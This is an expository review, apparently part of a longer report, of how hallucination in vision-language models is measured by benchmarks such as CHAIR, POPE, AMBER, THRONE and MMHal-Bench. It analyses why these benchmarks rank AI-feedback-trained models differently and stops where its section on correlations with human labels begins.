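# Disagreement among hallucination benchmarks in ranking vision-language models trained on AI feedback

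## How hallucination in image descriptions is reduced and measured

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and produces text, either a description of the image or an answer to a question about it. Most have three parts: an image encoder that turns the picture into numerical features, a large language model that writes the text, and a small network that converts the features into input the language model can use. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the usual training in two stages. Developers first train only the connecting network, on pairs of images and captions from the web. They then do instruction tuning, using examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a good response. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 and the starting point for much of the research on hallucination, has a language model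 of seven billion parameters and an image encoder of about 0.4 billion.

These models often hallucinate, meaning that they write statements the image does not support. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text that contradicts the image from text that contradicts knowledge about the world, such as an answer that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Only the first kind matters below. The contradiction can concern an object (a fence that isn't there), an attribute (blossoms described as pink when they are another colour) or a relation (people said to be standing around a woman and watching her when they are not).

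Grounding, a wider notion, is the degree to which a model's statements depend on, and agree with, what the image shows. A statement can be true and still poorly grounded. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, observed that many models claim a person is present whenever the image shows a street. When the street does have people in it, the claim is correct and no benchmark will count it as a hallucination, though the model may only have guessed. Such guessing seems to be common. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested several models on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 types of object. Roughly half of the objects the models made up were among the ten most frequent types in the collection.

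### Training on AI feedback

Instruction tuning gives a model good answers to imitate but no bad ones to avoid, and Yu and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination problem to this. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of answers to the same image and prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones.

In early work, people supplied the preferences. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the answer with fewer hallucinations. Yu and colleagues had annotators rewrite the wrong passages in about 1,400 answers and paired each corrected answer with its original. They also proposed collecting preferences from models as a next step.

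In AI feedback, a developer samples several answers from the base model (the model before preference optimization), and a labelling model judges which are more faithful to the image. A better and a worse answer become a training pair. RLAIF-V, a successor to RLHF-V, has an open model check the answers claim by claim. AI feedback is cheap and scales easily, but the labelling model can misread an image too, and its mistakes enter the training data.

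The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Older methods trained a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. DPO does without the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. For any reward r, the best model under that penalty gives each answer its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), up to a scaling factor that depends only on the prompt. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

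Solving this for r gives the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term for the scaling factor. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the scaling factor cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

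Here x is the image with its prompt, y_w is the preferred answer, and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the base model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, σ rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41 when β is 0.5, the value Yu and colleagues used in their variant of DPO.

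DPO trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones more strongly than it did at the start of training. The loss depends only on this relative change, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

The formula also doesn't check an answer against the image. Its only information about truth comes from the labels, and a model can learn anything that tends to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Yu and colleagues divide the differences between two such answers into the desired behaviour, a shallow bias that correlates with it, and random variation in wording. Length is an obvious candidate for the shallow bias. A short answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong, and if the labelling model prefers it for that reason, the trained model may learn to say less. Whether a benchmark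 would detect this depends on how it is scored.

### Scoring free descriptions

In a free-form test the model writes an open description or answer, and the scoring has to find the false statements in it. The oldest metric still in wide use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised for one-sentence captions. It comes in two versions:

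- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = descriptions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all descriptions

One example in the CHAIR paper is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a picture with no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is wrong, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and CHAIRs for this single caption is 1. A rule-based program searches captions for the 80 COCO object types, using a synonym list ("player" counts as "person") and preventing "hot dog" from being counted as a dog. It treats an object as present if either the COCO labels or the human-written captions of the image include it. The metric ignores anything outside the 80 types, whether right or wrong.

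CHAIR has no fixed set of images. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports a common setup of 500 random images from the COCO validation set and answers of up to 512 tokens (word pieces). *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same length limit and a prompt for a detailed description. Such descriptions can be much longer than a one-sentence caption, and length affects CHAIRs most. If every mention had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a description with four mentions would contain an error 19% of the time and one with twenty mentions 64% of the time, though the expected CHAIRi would be 5% for both.

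CHAIRi also depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Between the two prompts, the average answer length of LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, rose from 64 to 91, and its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. LLaVA scored slightly better than another model, MultiModal-GPT, with the first prompt and slightly worse with the second.

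Object HalBench is a more standardised version of CHAIR. Yu and colleagues' form of it uses 300 COCO validation images and eight different prompts for a detailed description. ChatGPT extracts the objects that an answer mentions, because Yu and colleagues found it more accurate than exact word matching, but it does not grade the answer. The scoring then compares the extracted objects with the COCO labels. The mention-level rate corresponds to CHAIRi. The response-level rate is close to CHAIRs, except that it leaves out answers that mention no COCO object.

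The same paper's results show that a good score here can mean little. LRV, a model whose developers reduced hallucination by limiting the length of its answers, had a response-level rate of 32%, compared with 63% for LLaVA. But when human annotators checked a mixed set of descriptions and short answers for errors of every type, they found at least one in 83% of LRV's answers and 81% of LLaVA's.

AMBER, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, has a free-form part and a yes/no part. In the free-form part, AMBER-g, the model gets the prompt "Describe this image." for each of 1,004 images. Human annotators marked the visible objects in each one, background included, and their labels span 337 object types, over four times as many as COCO's. A language toolkit pulls the nouns out of a description and keeps those on AMBER's object list. Write R for the objects that remain and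 A for the objects that the annotators marked in the image. Then:

- CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| ÷ |R|, the share of named objects that are absent
- Cover = |R ∩ A| ÷ |A|, the share of objects present that the description names
- Hal = the share of descriptions in which CHAIR is above zero
- Cog = the share of named objects that are on a list of likely inventions for that image, which the annotators drew up in advance

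Wang and colleagues mention that the rules can lead the toolkit to mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit, or to wrongly count "water" as a hallucinated object when a description says "water bottle".

AMBER's Cover metric measures object recall, which CHAIR alone does not. Rohrbach and colleagues deliberately left coverage out because nobody expects a caption to list everything in a scene. That reason is weaker for long descriptions. When Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different points, both Cover and Hal rose with length, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by stopping earlier. Some later papers, including *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), therefore report recall alongside CHAIR.

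Two papers can both report CHAIRi but calculate it differently. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that AMBER computes its scores for each image and then averages them, while CHAIR on COCO and Object HalBench pool the mentions from all images first. Suppose one description names a single object and gets it wrong, and another names nine and gets them all right. CHAIRi is 10% if the mentions are pooled and 50% if the per-image scores are averaged.

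### Scoring yes/no answers

A yes/no test removes the problem of finding claims in running text. Li and colleagues proposed one, POPE, partly because CHAIR scores varied so much with the prompt. Each question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The original version has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. It repeats this in three settings that pick the absent objects differently, for a total of 9,000 questions. The random setting draws absent objects at random, the popular setting takes the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial setting takes objects that usually appear together with the ones in the picture, which makes it the hardest. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses an extended version with two more image collections and 27,000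 questions in total. POPE is still in use, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

Besides accuracy, the share of correct answers, POPE results include three standard measures that treat "yes" as the answer of interest:

- precision = of the questions the model answers with "yes", the share where "yes" is right
- recall = of the questions where "yes" is right, the share the model answers with "yes"
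- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. Papers also report the yes-ratio, the share of questions a model answers "yes", which should be near 50% on a balanced test.

The yes-ratio, the share of questions a model answers with "yes", is worth checking first because a model can get a moderate F1 without using the image. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial settings, which gave it a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. A high yes-ratio also weakens one argument for POPE, that its results are stable across question wordings. Li and colleagues showed that LLaVA's F1 varied little across four wordings (a standard deviation of 0.8 points, against 3.2 for CHAIRi across four captioning prompts). But LLaVA said "yes" to at least 95% of the questions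 in their main results, and a model that nearly always says "yes" will look stable under any wording.

AMBER-d, the yes/no part of AMBER, has 14,216 questions on the same 1,004 images, covering attributes and relations as well as objects (one template is "Is there direct contact between the {object 1} and {object 2} in this image?"). Wang and colleagues compute precision and recall for the answer "no", whereas POPE uses "yes", so recall on AMBER-d is the share of false suggestions that the model rejects. A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7% on POPE and 0% on AMBER-d. mPLUG-Owl, an early model, almost always answered "yes" on both tests, and its F1 was about 67% on POPE and 19% on AMBER-d. The two F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable, although results tables often list them side by side.

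Li and colleagues checked whether yes/no answers reflect what a model would write unprompted, using two models. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects that the model denied on POPE, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. This is decent evidence, though InstructBLIP's captions elsewhere in the paper average about eight words, and captions that short mention few objects that could contradict its answers. Sun and colleagues reported that yes/no results sometimes disagree with a model's detailed descriptions, and Yu and colleagues dropped yes/no tests from their hallucination evaluation for much the same reason.

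### Scoring with a judge

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open-ended questions, each with its own image, across eight question types and twelve object topics. The types include attributes, counting, comparison, spatial relations and objects that do not exist. One question is whether the jam on the bread is strawberry, but the picture shows only toast. The authors chose questions that made the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA hallucinate.

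This benchmark uses a language model, GPT-4, as a judge to grade answers. GPT-4 receives the question, the model's answer, a human-written reference answer and the names of the objects in the image, but not the image itself. The benchmark reports an average score (higher is better) and a hallucination rate (lower is better). Sun and colleagues checked the answers of two models and found that GPT-4 agreed with humans 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on this benchmark because the information it receives about each image is incomplete, so they used human raters for the hallucination rate instead. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

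The table sorts the six tests by the properties that are most likely to matter when their results differ.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Scoring | Errors covered | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | free-form | rules | objects | often 500 images |
| Object HalBench | free-form | rules, after a language model extracts the objects | objects | 300 images |
| AMBER-g | free-form | rules | objects | 1,004 images |
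| AMBER-d | yes/no | rules | objects, attributes, relations | 14,216 questions |
| POPE | yes/no | rules | objects | 9,000 questions |
| MMHal-Bench | free-form | judge | objects, attributes, relations and more | 96 questions |

Most pairs of benchmarks differ in several ways at once, which makes their disagreements hard to explain. If a model does well on CHAIR and badly on MMHal-Bench, the cause could be the judge, the error types or the small number of questions. CHAIR and POPE are easier to compare because both use rule-based scoring and cover COCO objects, so they differ mainly in answer format.

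### When two scores order the same models differently

For a hypothetical image containing ten objects, Model A names six that are present and two that are not. Model B names three, all of them present.

Model A has a CHAIRi of 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, and model B has 0%, so B is better by that measure. The precision, recall and F1 used for yes/no questions can also be applied to descriptions. Precision is then the share of named objects that are really there (1 minus CHAIRi), and recall is object recall. A has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, while B has a precision of 100% and a recall of 30%. A is better by F1, with a score of about 0.67 against about 0.46 for B.

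The two metrics disagree because only one of them penalizes a description for leaving objects out, and CHAIRi does not. Which metric is more appropriate depends on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people who relied on automatic captions, in which some cared more about correctness and others more about coverage.

To compare whole lists of models one needs a number for how well two orders agree. Spearman's rank correlation does this. Rank the n models on each benchmark, take the difference d between the two ranks of each model, and compute

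$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For models A and B it is −1, because CHAIRi and F1 rank them in opposite orders. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead assesses hallucination benchmarks with Pearson's correlation, which also takes into account the size of the gaps between scores.

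Wang and colleagues published scores for nine models, and the rankings by CHAIR on AMBER-g and by F1 on AMBER-d have a rank correlation of 0.83. (Between CHAIR and Cover it is only 0.21.) But the nine include GPT-4V, first on both lists, and mPLUG-Owl, last on both, and almost any sensible test would place those two correctly. Four models (CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2) share places three to six on both lists, and among these the rank correlation is −0.8. Four models are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that benchmarks can agree about which models are very good or very bad and still disagree about models that are close together. Models that different developers have trained from the same base model are often that close.

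Sun and colleagues' own model, though trained on human feedback, is an early example of hallucination measures disagreeing. At seven billion parameters, preference training raised its MMHal-Bench score from 1.76 to 2.05. Its hallucination rate on the same benchmark went from 67% to 68%, a difference of about one question, and its F1 on POPE fell from 82.7% to 81.5%. Someone who read only one of these results could conclude that the training had reduced hallucination, done nothing or made it slightly worse.

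## Free-form descriptions and yes/no questions on the same images: the THRONE study

Testing the same models in both formats on similar images is the clearest way to find out whether answer format changes their ranking. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with eleven models. It compared their results on the THRONE benchmark, which scores long descriptions of COCO images, with their results on POPE's yes/no questions.

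Kaul and colleagues call a false statement in an open description a Type I hallucination, and a wrong answer to a question about a specific thing a Type II hallucination. (The terms are unrelated to Type I and Type II errors in statistics.) In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 is asked "What is happening in this image?" and answers that a man is hanging clothes on a clothesline attached to a moving car. It doesn't mention a traffic light. When asked whether there is a traffic light, it says yes and adds that the man is near it, although the picture has none. Kaul and colleagues use the description to illustrate Type I hallucination, so the example shows both types.

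Another example shows the opposite. A model's description of a fruit stand includes bananas, apples and oranges, but the COCO labels include only bananas. When asked directly, the model correctly answers that there are no apples or oranges. A yes/no test would therefore miss the two errors that a free-form test would find.

### How THRONE scores a description

Each model gets the prompt "Describe this image in detail." for all 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set. A separate language model receives the description without the image and answers a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" for each of the 80 COCO classes, which gives 400,000 image-class pairs per model tested. A "yes" for a class that is absent from the image's labels counts as a hallucination.

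Kaul and colleagues use three versions of FLAN-T5, an open language model, with 0.25, 0.78 and 3 billion parameters. Each version answers three wordings of the question, which gives nine answers per combination, and the combination counts only if all nine agree. For most of the tested models, this rule discards between 2.4% and 3.6% of combinations, or two or three classes per image, which is significant when a description may name only a handful. But the rule hardly affects the order of the models. With a simple majority vote, MiniGPT-4's precision falls from 79.9% to 73.0%, but the rank correlation between the two voting rules is above 0.94 on every metric.

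The main score combines precision and recall:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1. THRONE uses β = 0.5, which gives precision twice the importance of recall, because the benchmark is meant to catch false claims. The hypothetical models A and B from the previous section have F0.5 scores of 0.71 and 0.68, so A still scores higher, but by much less than on F1. Kaul and colleagues calculate precision and recall for each class and average over the classes, so that very common objects such as people don't dominate the result.

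CHAIR's score does not include recall, so a model could get a perfect result by naming one object correctly in one image and writing "A natural scene" for every other image.

Kaul and colleagues also object that CHAIR's word matching works badly on long descriptions. It treats "seat" as a synonym of "chair", so it counts a toilet seat as a chair. The description of the fruit stand calls the presentation appealing to "customers" and the sight inviting to "shoppers", and CHAIR counts a hallucinated person, although the text does not claim that anyone is there.

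Kaul and colleagues compared THRONE and CHAIR with human judgement on 165 descriptions, 15 from each model. They oversampled cases where the methods disagreed and corrected for this in the estimate. They estimated the precision of hallucination judgements at 96% for THRONE and 91% for CHAIR. On the descriptions where the two methods disagreed, 8% of THRONE's judgements and 23% of CHAIR's were wrong. THRONE's most common errors came from class definitions. COCO's "tv" class includes computer monitors, but FLAN-T5 does not classify a monitor as a television.

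This is good evidence that THRONE evaluates descriptions more accurately than CHAIR. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because 15 descriptions per model are too few to show whether the remaining errors lower some models' scores more than others'.

### Asking about every object

POPE's questions cover at most 12 of the 80 classes for each of 500 images. Kaul and colleagues also built POPE-C ("POPE-Complete"), which has the same kind of question about every class for all 5,000 images. Scores fell for all eleven models. F1 fell from 86.1% to 69.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 73.0% to 14.3% for LLaVA-1.3, an earlier version. LLaVA-1.3's precision on POPE-C was 7.7%, so more than nine in ten of its "yes" answers were wrong.

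Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates Type II hallucination. POPE does miss most of the false answers a model would give, because it leaves out most of the possible questions. But a large part of the fall in F1 from POPE to POPE-C is arithmetic. Suppose an image contains 3 of the 80 classes, and a model recognises all three but wrongly answers "yes" for one in ten absent classes. With questions about three absent classes, the model gives 0.3 false "yes" answers on average and its precision is about 91%. With questions about all 77, it gives 7.7 and its precision is 28%. The model is equally reliable on each question in both cases, so a bias towards "yes" lowers the score much more on POPE-C than on POPE.

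### How well the rankings agree

Across the eleven models, THRONE has a rank correlation of 0.2 with POPE and 0.4 with POPE-C. Kaul and colleagues also ran THRONE on about 5,000 images from Objects365, which has a larger vocabulary than COCO and was not in the models' training data. The rank correlation between THRONE on COCO and THRONE on Objects365 is 0.9. At face value, the ranking depends much more on the answer format than on the images.

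The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the 0.9 excludes one model as an outlier and the other two coefficients don't. From the published scores, the outlier appears to be LLaVA-1.5, which ranks ninth of eleven on COCO and second on Objects365. With all eleven models included, those scores give a coefficient of 0.70. LLaVA-1.5 also did well on POPE and badly on THRONE, so excluding it from that comparison would probably raise the 0.2. Excluding it is awkward because much of the later work on AI feedback uses it as the base model.

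Besides answer format, THRONE and POPE differ in their metrics (F0.5 for THRONE, F1 for POPE) and in the images and classes they cover. Ranking the models by F1 from THRONE's published scores gives a correlation of 0.83 with its official ranking. Kaul and colleagues also rescored the same descriptions on only the kind of sample that POPE uses, and that ranking has a correlation of 0.80 with the full one. Both choices change the ranking, but neither lowers the correlation to anywhere near 0.2. The answer format probably explains a good part of the remaining disagreement, since POPE-C, which removes the difference in sampling, still reaches a correlation of only 0.4.

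In the abstract of *THRONE*, Kaul and colleagues describe the two kinds of hallucination as "often anti-correlated". They make a stronger claim in the abstract on the conference website, that Type I hallucination "often increases" when Type II goes down. Both coefficients are positive, so they don't support either statement, but they are also very uncertain. With eleven models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.2 runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, which is compatible with either a moderate negative correlation or a fairly strong positive one.

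Comparing three models with their successors gives better support for the abstract's claim. The successors generally did better on POPE and POPE-C, but all three did worse on THRONE with COCO images. The table gives their F0.5 scores in per cent.

| Older and newer model | THRONE on COCO | THRONE on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter v2 and v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
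| LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Two of the losses on COCO are smaller than one point, and the only large one belongs to LLaVA-1.5. There are no losses on Objects365. A later LLaVA model built on the Mistral language model came first on both image sets. So the claim that progress on yes/no questions makes descriptions worse rests mostly on one model and one image set.

A training experiment in the same paper is more informative about models that share a base. Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with an extra task in its instruction data, which required the model to list objects before responding, give the rough location of those that were present and mark the others as absent. When the retrained model also made this list at test time, its THRONE score rose from 66.8% to 84.1% and its F1 on POPE from 86.1% to 86.7%. Without the list at test time, THRONE still rose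 to 78.6%, but F1 on POPE fell to 84.8%. The fall came entirely from the model confirming fewer of the objects that were present, which lowered recall from 90.8% to 86.4%, while precision improved from 81.9% to 83.2%.

None of the eleven models in the main comparison was trained on AI feedback. They are early models from several developers, with different image encoders and language models of about seven billion parameters. A low correlation among them shows that the two formats can rank models differently, but not how often this happens among checkpoints trained from one base model.

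### Later comparisons of the two formats

Other researchers have since found the same contradictions within single models. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, LLaVA-1.5 wrote 500 descriptions and then answered a yes/no question about each object it had named. It answered "no" for about 10% of the objects, and a combination of three object detectors usually found that those objects were absent. Li and colleagues found almost no such contradictions, but they started from objects that the models had denied on POPE, most of which a short caption would never mention.

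Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, checked such answers by hand. When LLaVA-1.5 answered that an object from its own description was not in the image, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. They then used the contradictions as AI feedback, preferring whichever of several descriptions of an image had the fewest claims that the model contradicted when asked about them. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on the free-form descriptions in AMBER-g fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, and its F1 on the yes/no questions in AMBER-d rose from 74.7% to 85.2%, so improvement in one format doesn't have to make a model worse in the other.

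Yes/no answers can also be wrong when the caption is right. In *VOPE*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked eight models similar questions about objects in their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 denied the presence of 13.6% of the objects it had named, and 19% of these denials were wrong. The newer and stronger Qwen2.5-VL denied 15.2%, and 44% of its denials were wrong. A developer who used Qwen2.5-VL's denials as training labels would often penalize it for correct descriptions.

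In *Intervene-All-Paths*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation for why one model would give two different answers about the same object. They altered LLaVA-1.5's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier parts of its input, including the image. The words of the answer could no longer draw on the image directly, but the words of the prompt still could. POPE accuracy fell by less than 2 points, while on free descriptions CHAIRs rose from 52.2% to 62.4% and CHAIRi from 14.6% to 32.4%.

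A likely reason is that a POPE question names the object, so the model can compare the name with the image while processing the question and use the result in its answer. "Describe this image" names no object, so the model has to use the image as it generates the description. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between benchmarks because it changes one thing inside one model and measures the effect in both formats. It also makes it plausible that training could improve one route from the image to the answer without changing the other.

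Qian and colleagues compared five methods for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 without retraining. Visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for the real image and a distorted copy, raised POPE accuracy in all three settings but also raised CHAIRs from 52.2% to 58.2%. AD-HH, which suppresses parts of the attention mechanism that rely too much on text, lowered CHAIRs to 33.2% and left POPE accuracy almost unchanged. Two other methods, including Qian and colleagues' own, improved both. Across the five methods and the unmodified model, the rank correlation between POPE accuracy and CHAIRs is between 0.49 and 0.67, depending on the POPE setting.

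The scores that Long and colleagues published also allow a rough repeat of THRONE's comparison on newer models. Across their eight models, the rankings by hallucination in captions and by error rate on POPE have a correlation of 0.62, well above THRONE's 0.2. However, LLaVA-1.5 is last in both rankings, and without it the correlation drops to 0.43. Their caption score also leaves out any object whose presence the model denies when asked, so yes/no answers affect both rankings, which probably inflates the correlation.

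A related gap appears in *CaptionQA* (2025), which compares how well models answer multiple-choice questions from an image and from a caption they wrote for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart with the image and 17.2 points apart with the captions. Caption scores depend on how much useful detail the captions contain and whether it is true, so they don't measure hallucination alone. But the result is evidence against using a model's answers to questions as a substitute for testing what it writes.

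## Eight feedback-trained models compared with human labels: the RLAIF-V results

None of the eleven models in *THRONE* was trained on AI feedback, and a low correlation between two automatic benchmarks doesn't show which is more accurate. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) helps with both problems. Its main table includes eight models trained on preferences, with scores on four automatic benchmarks, and human annotators also checked 146 answers from each model for hallucinations. Recent work, such as *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), still uses RLAIF-V's training data and three of its four automatic benchmarks.

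### How RLAIF-V builds its training pairs

RLAIF-V turns a model's own answers into preference pairs in five steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt about the same image several times, with only the random seed changing between attempts.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. The language model turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
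4. An open vision-language model, the labeller, receives the image and each question. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", it has rejected the claim.
5. Of two answers with different numbers of rejected claims, the one with fewer becomes the preferred answer and the other the rejected answer.

The first step is meant to prevent the shallow bias described earlier, in which a model learns a style that happens to go with correct answers. Two answers from one model under the same settings differ mostly in what they claim, whereas a preferred answer written by a person or a stronger model will also differ from the rejected one in vocabulary and structure.

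Splitting the answers makes the labeller's task easier, because an open model often can't grade a long description reliably but can usually answer a question about one detail, such as a clock. People who checked a sample of the pairs agreed with 96.7% of those made by splitting answers and 66.7% of those made by having the labeller grade whole answers.

But counting rejected claims favours short answers. If the labeller rejects two of twelve claims in one description and one of three in another, the second description wins, even though a larger share of its claims were rejected. Yu and colleagues therefore drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word in average length. This balances the number of words but not the number of objects mentioned. In later tests by other researchers, the 7B model named fewer of the objects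 present than its base model did.

Training then uses ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. After each round, the newly trained model produces the answers for the next round, because pairs made from an older model's answers gradually stop resembling the current model's output. Each of the four rounds uses 4,000 prompts from collections that include everyday photographs, film stills, landmarks and questions about text in images. For the 7B model, collecting the feedback took 48 hours on eight GPUs and training took 6 hours.

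The 7B version starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B and uses LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model, as the labeller. The 12B version starts from OmniLMM, which labels its own answers. A model can correct some of its own mistakes this way because, as Han and colleagues found with LLaVA-1.5, a model is usually right when it denies that an object from its own description is there. But self-labelling can't remove a mistake that the model makes both when it describes an image and when it answers a question about it. If OmniLMM describes a bench that isn't there and also answers "yes" when asked about it, the claim passes.

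Yu and colleagues also use the trained model to choose among its own answers at test time. They generate 16 or 32 candidates and keep the one with the highest DPO reward divided by its length, because the undivided reward favours short answers. This lowered the hallucination rate in the human evaluation from 44.5% to 39.7% for the 7B model and from 35.6% to 29.5% for the 12B model. The step has no equivalent for yes/no tests, whose answers are a single word, so the comparison below uses the two models without it.

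### The human labels and RefoMB

The human labels come from MHumanEval, a test Yu and colleagues introduced in the earlier RLHF-V paper to cover more than object errors and short questions. Its 146 prompts consist of 50 requests for long descriptions from Object HalBench and all 96 questions from MMHal-Bench. Annotators for RLHF-V marked each false passage and its type. To save money, annotators for RLAIF-V recorded only whether an answer contained a hallucination.

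The RLAIF-V paper also introduced a benchmark, RefoMB, with 120 images and three instructions for each. The instructions range from describing the people in a picture to reasoning about their relationships or writing a story. GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and judges which has fewer hallucinations. This gives a trustworthiness win rate, on which GPT-4V itself would score 50%. GPT-4 judges overall helpfulness separately.

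In RefoMB, GPT-4 judges answers using a written description of the image instead of the image itself. The descriptions average 706 words, far more than GPT-4 gets on MMHal-Bench. GPT-4V drafted them, and annotators corrected and extended the drafts over at least three rounds. Yu and colleagues sampled 100 comparisons between pairs of answers from each benchmark, and a human annotator agreed with 96 of the verdicts on RefoMB and 85 on MMHal-Bench. The RefoMB scores in the main table come from only 99 of its 360 instructions, so each model's win rate has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

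### Opposite rankings for RLHF-V and POVID

The eight models learned from different kinds of feedback. LLaVA-RLHF (by Sun and colleagues) and RLHF-V used human feedback. Silkie used GPT-4V's ratings of answers by twelve models. HA-DPO, POVID and AMP-MEG used rules to construct pairs of better and worse answers, for example by treating an answer to a distorted image as the worse one. The table lists the models from best to worst by human labels, with all scores as percentages. Lower is better for the human labels, Object HalBench (the share of answers with a hallucinated object) and MMHal-Bench (the hallucination rate), while higher is better for RefoMB (trustworthiness) and AMBER-d (accuracy).

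| Model | Size | Feedback from | Human labels | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | RefoMB | AMBER-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 12B | 12B | itself | 35.6 | 4.5 | 32.3 | 58.1 | 88.0 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 7B | LLaVA-NeXT | 44.5 | 10.5 | 32.3 | 47.2 | 76.8 |
| HA-DPO | 7B | rules | 53.4 | 39.9 | 60.4 | 39.9 | 75.2 |
| Silkie | 10B | GPT-4V | 54.1 | 27.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 | 82.2 |
| AMP-MEG | 13B | rules | 54.8 | 31.7 | 36.5 | 30.3 | 79.5 |
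| RLHF-V | 13B | people | 55.5 | 12.2 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 72.6 |
| POVID | 7B | rules | 67.8 | 48.1 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 82.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 13B | people | 72.6 | 38.1 | 62.5 | 26.3 | 79.7 |

RLHF-V and POVID nearly swap ranks between Object HalBench and AMBER-d. RLHF-V is third on Object HalBench, with hallucinated objects in 12.2% of its answers, and last on AMBER-d. POVID has the highest hallucination rate on Object HalBench, 48.1%, and the second-best accuracy on AMBER-d. Annotators found hallucinations in 81 of RLHF-V's 146 answers and in 99 of POVID's, so the human labels also favour RLHF-V, but by much less than Object HalBench does.

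RLAIF-V 12B is first or joint first on every test, but the benchmarks rank most of the other models differently. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between Object HalBench and AMBER-d accuracy is 0.02.

### Rank correlations with the human labels

Yu and colleagues don't report rank correlations. The coefficients here are new calculations from their published scores.

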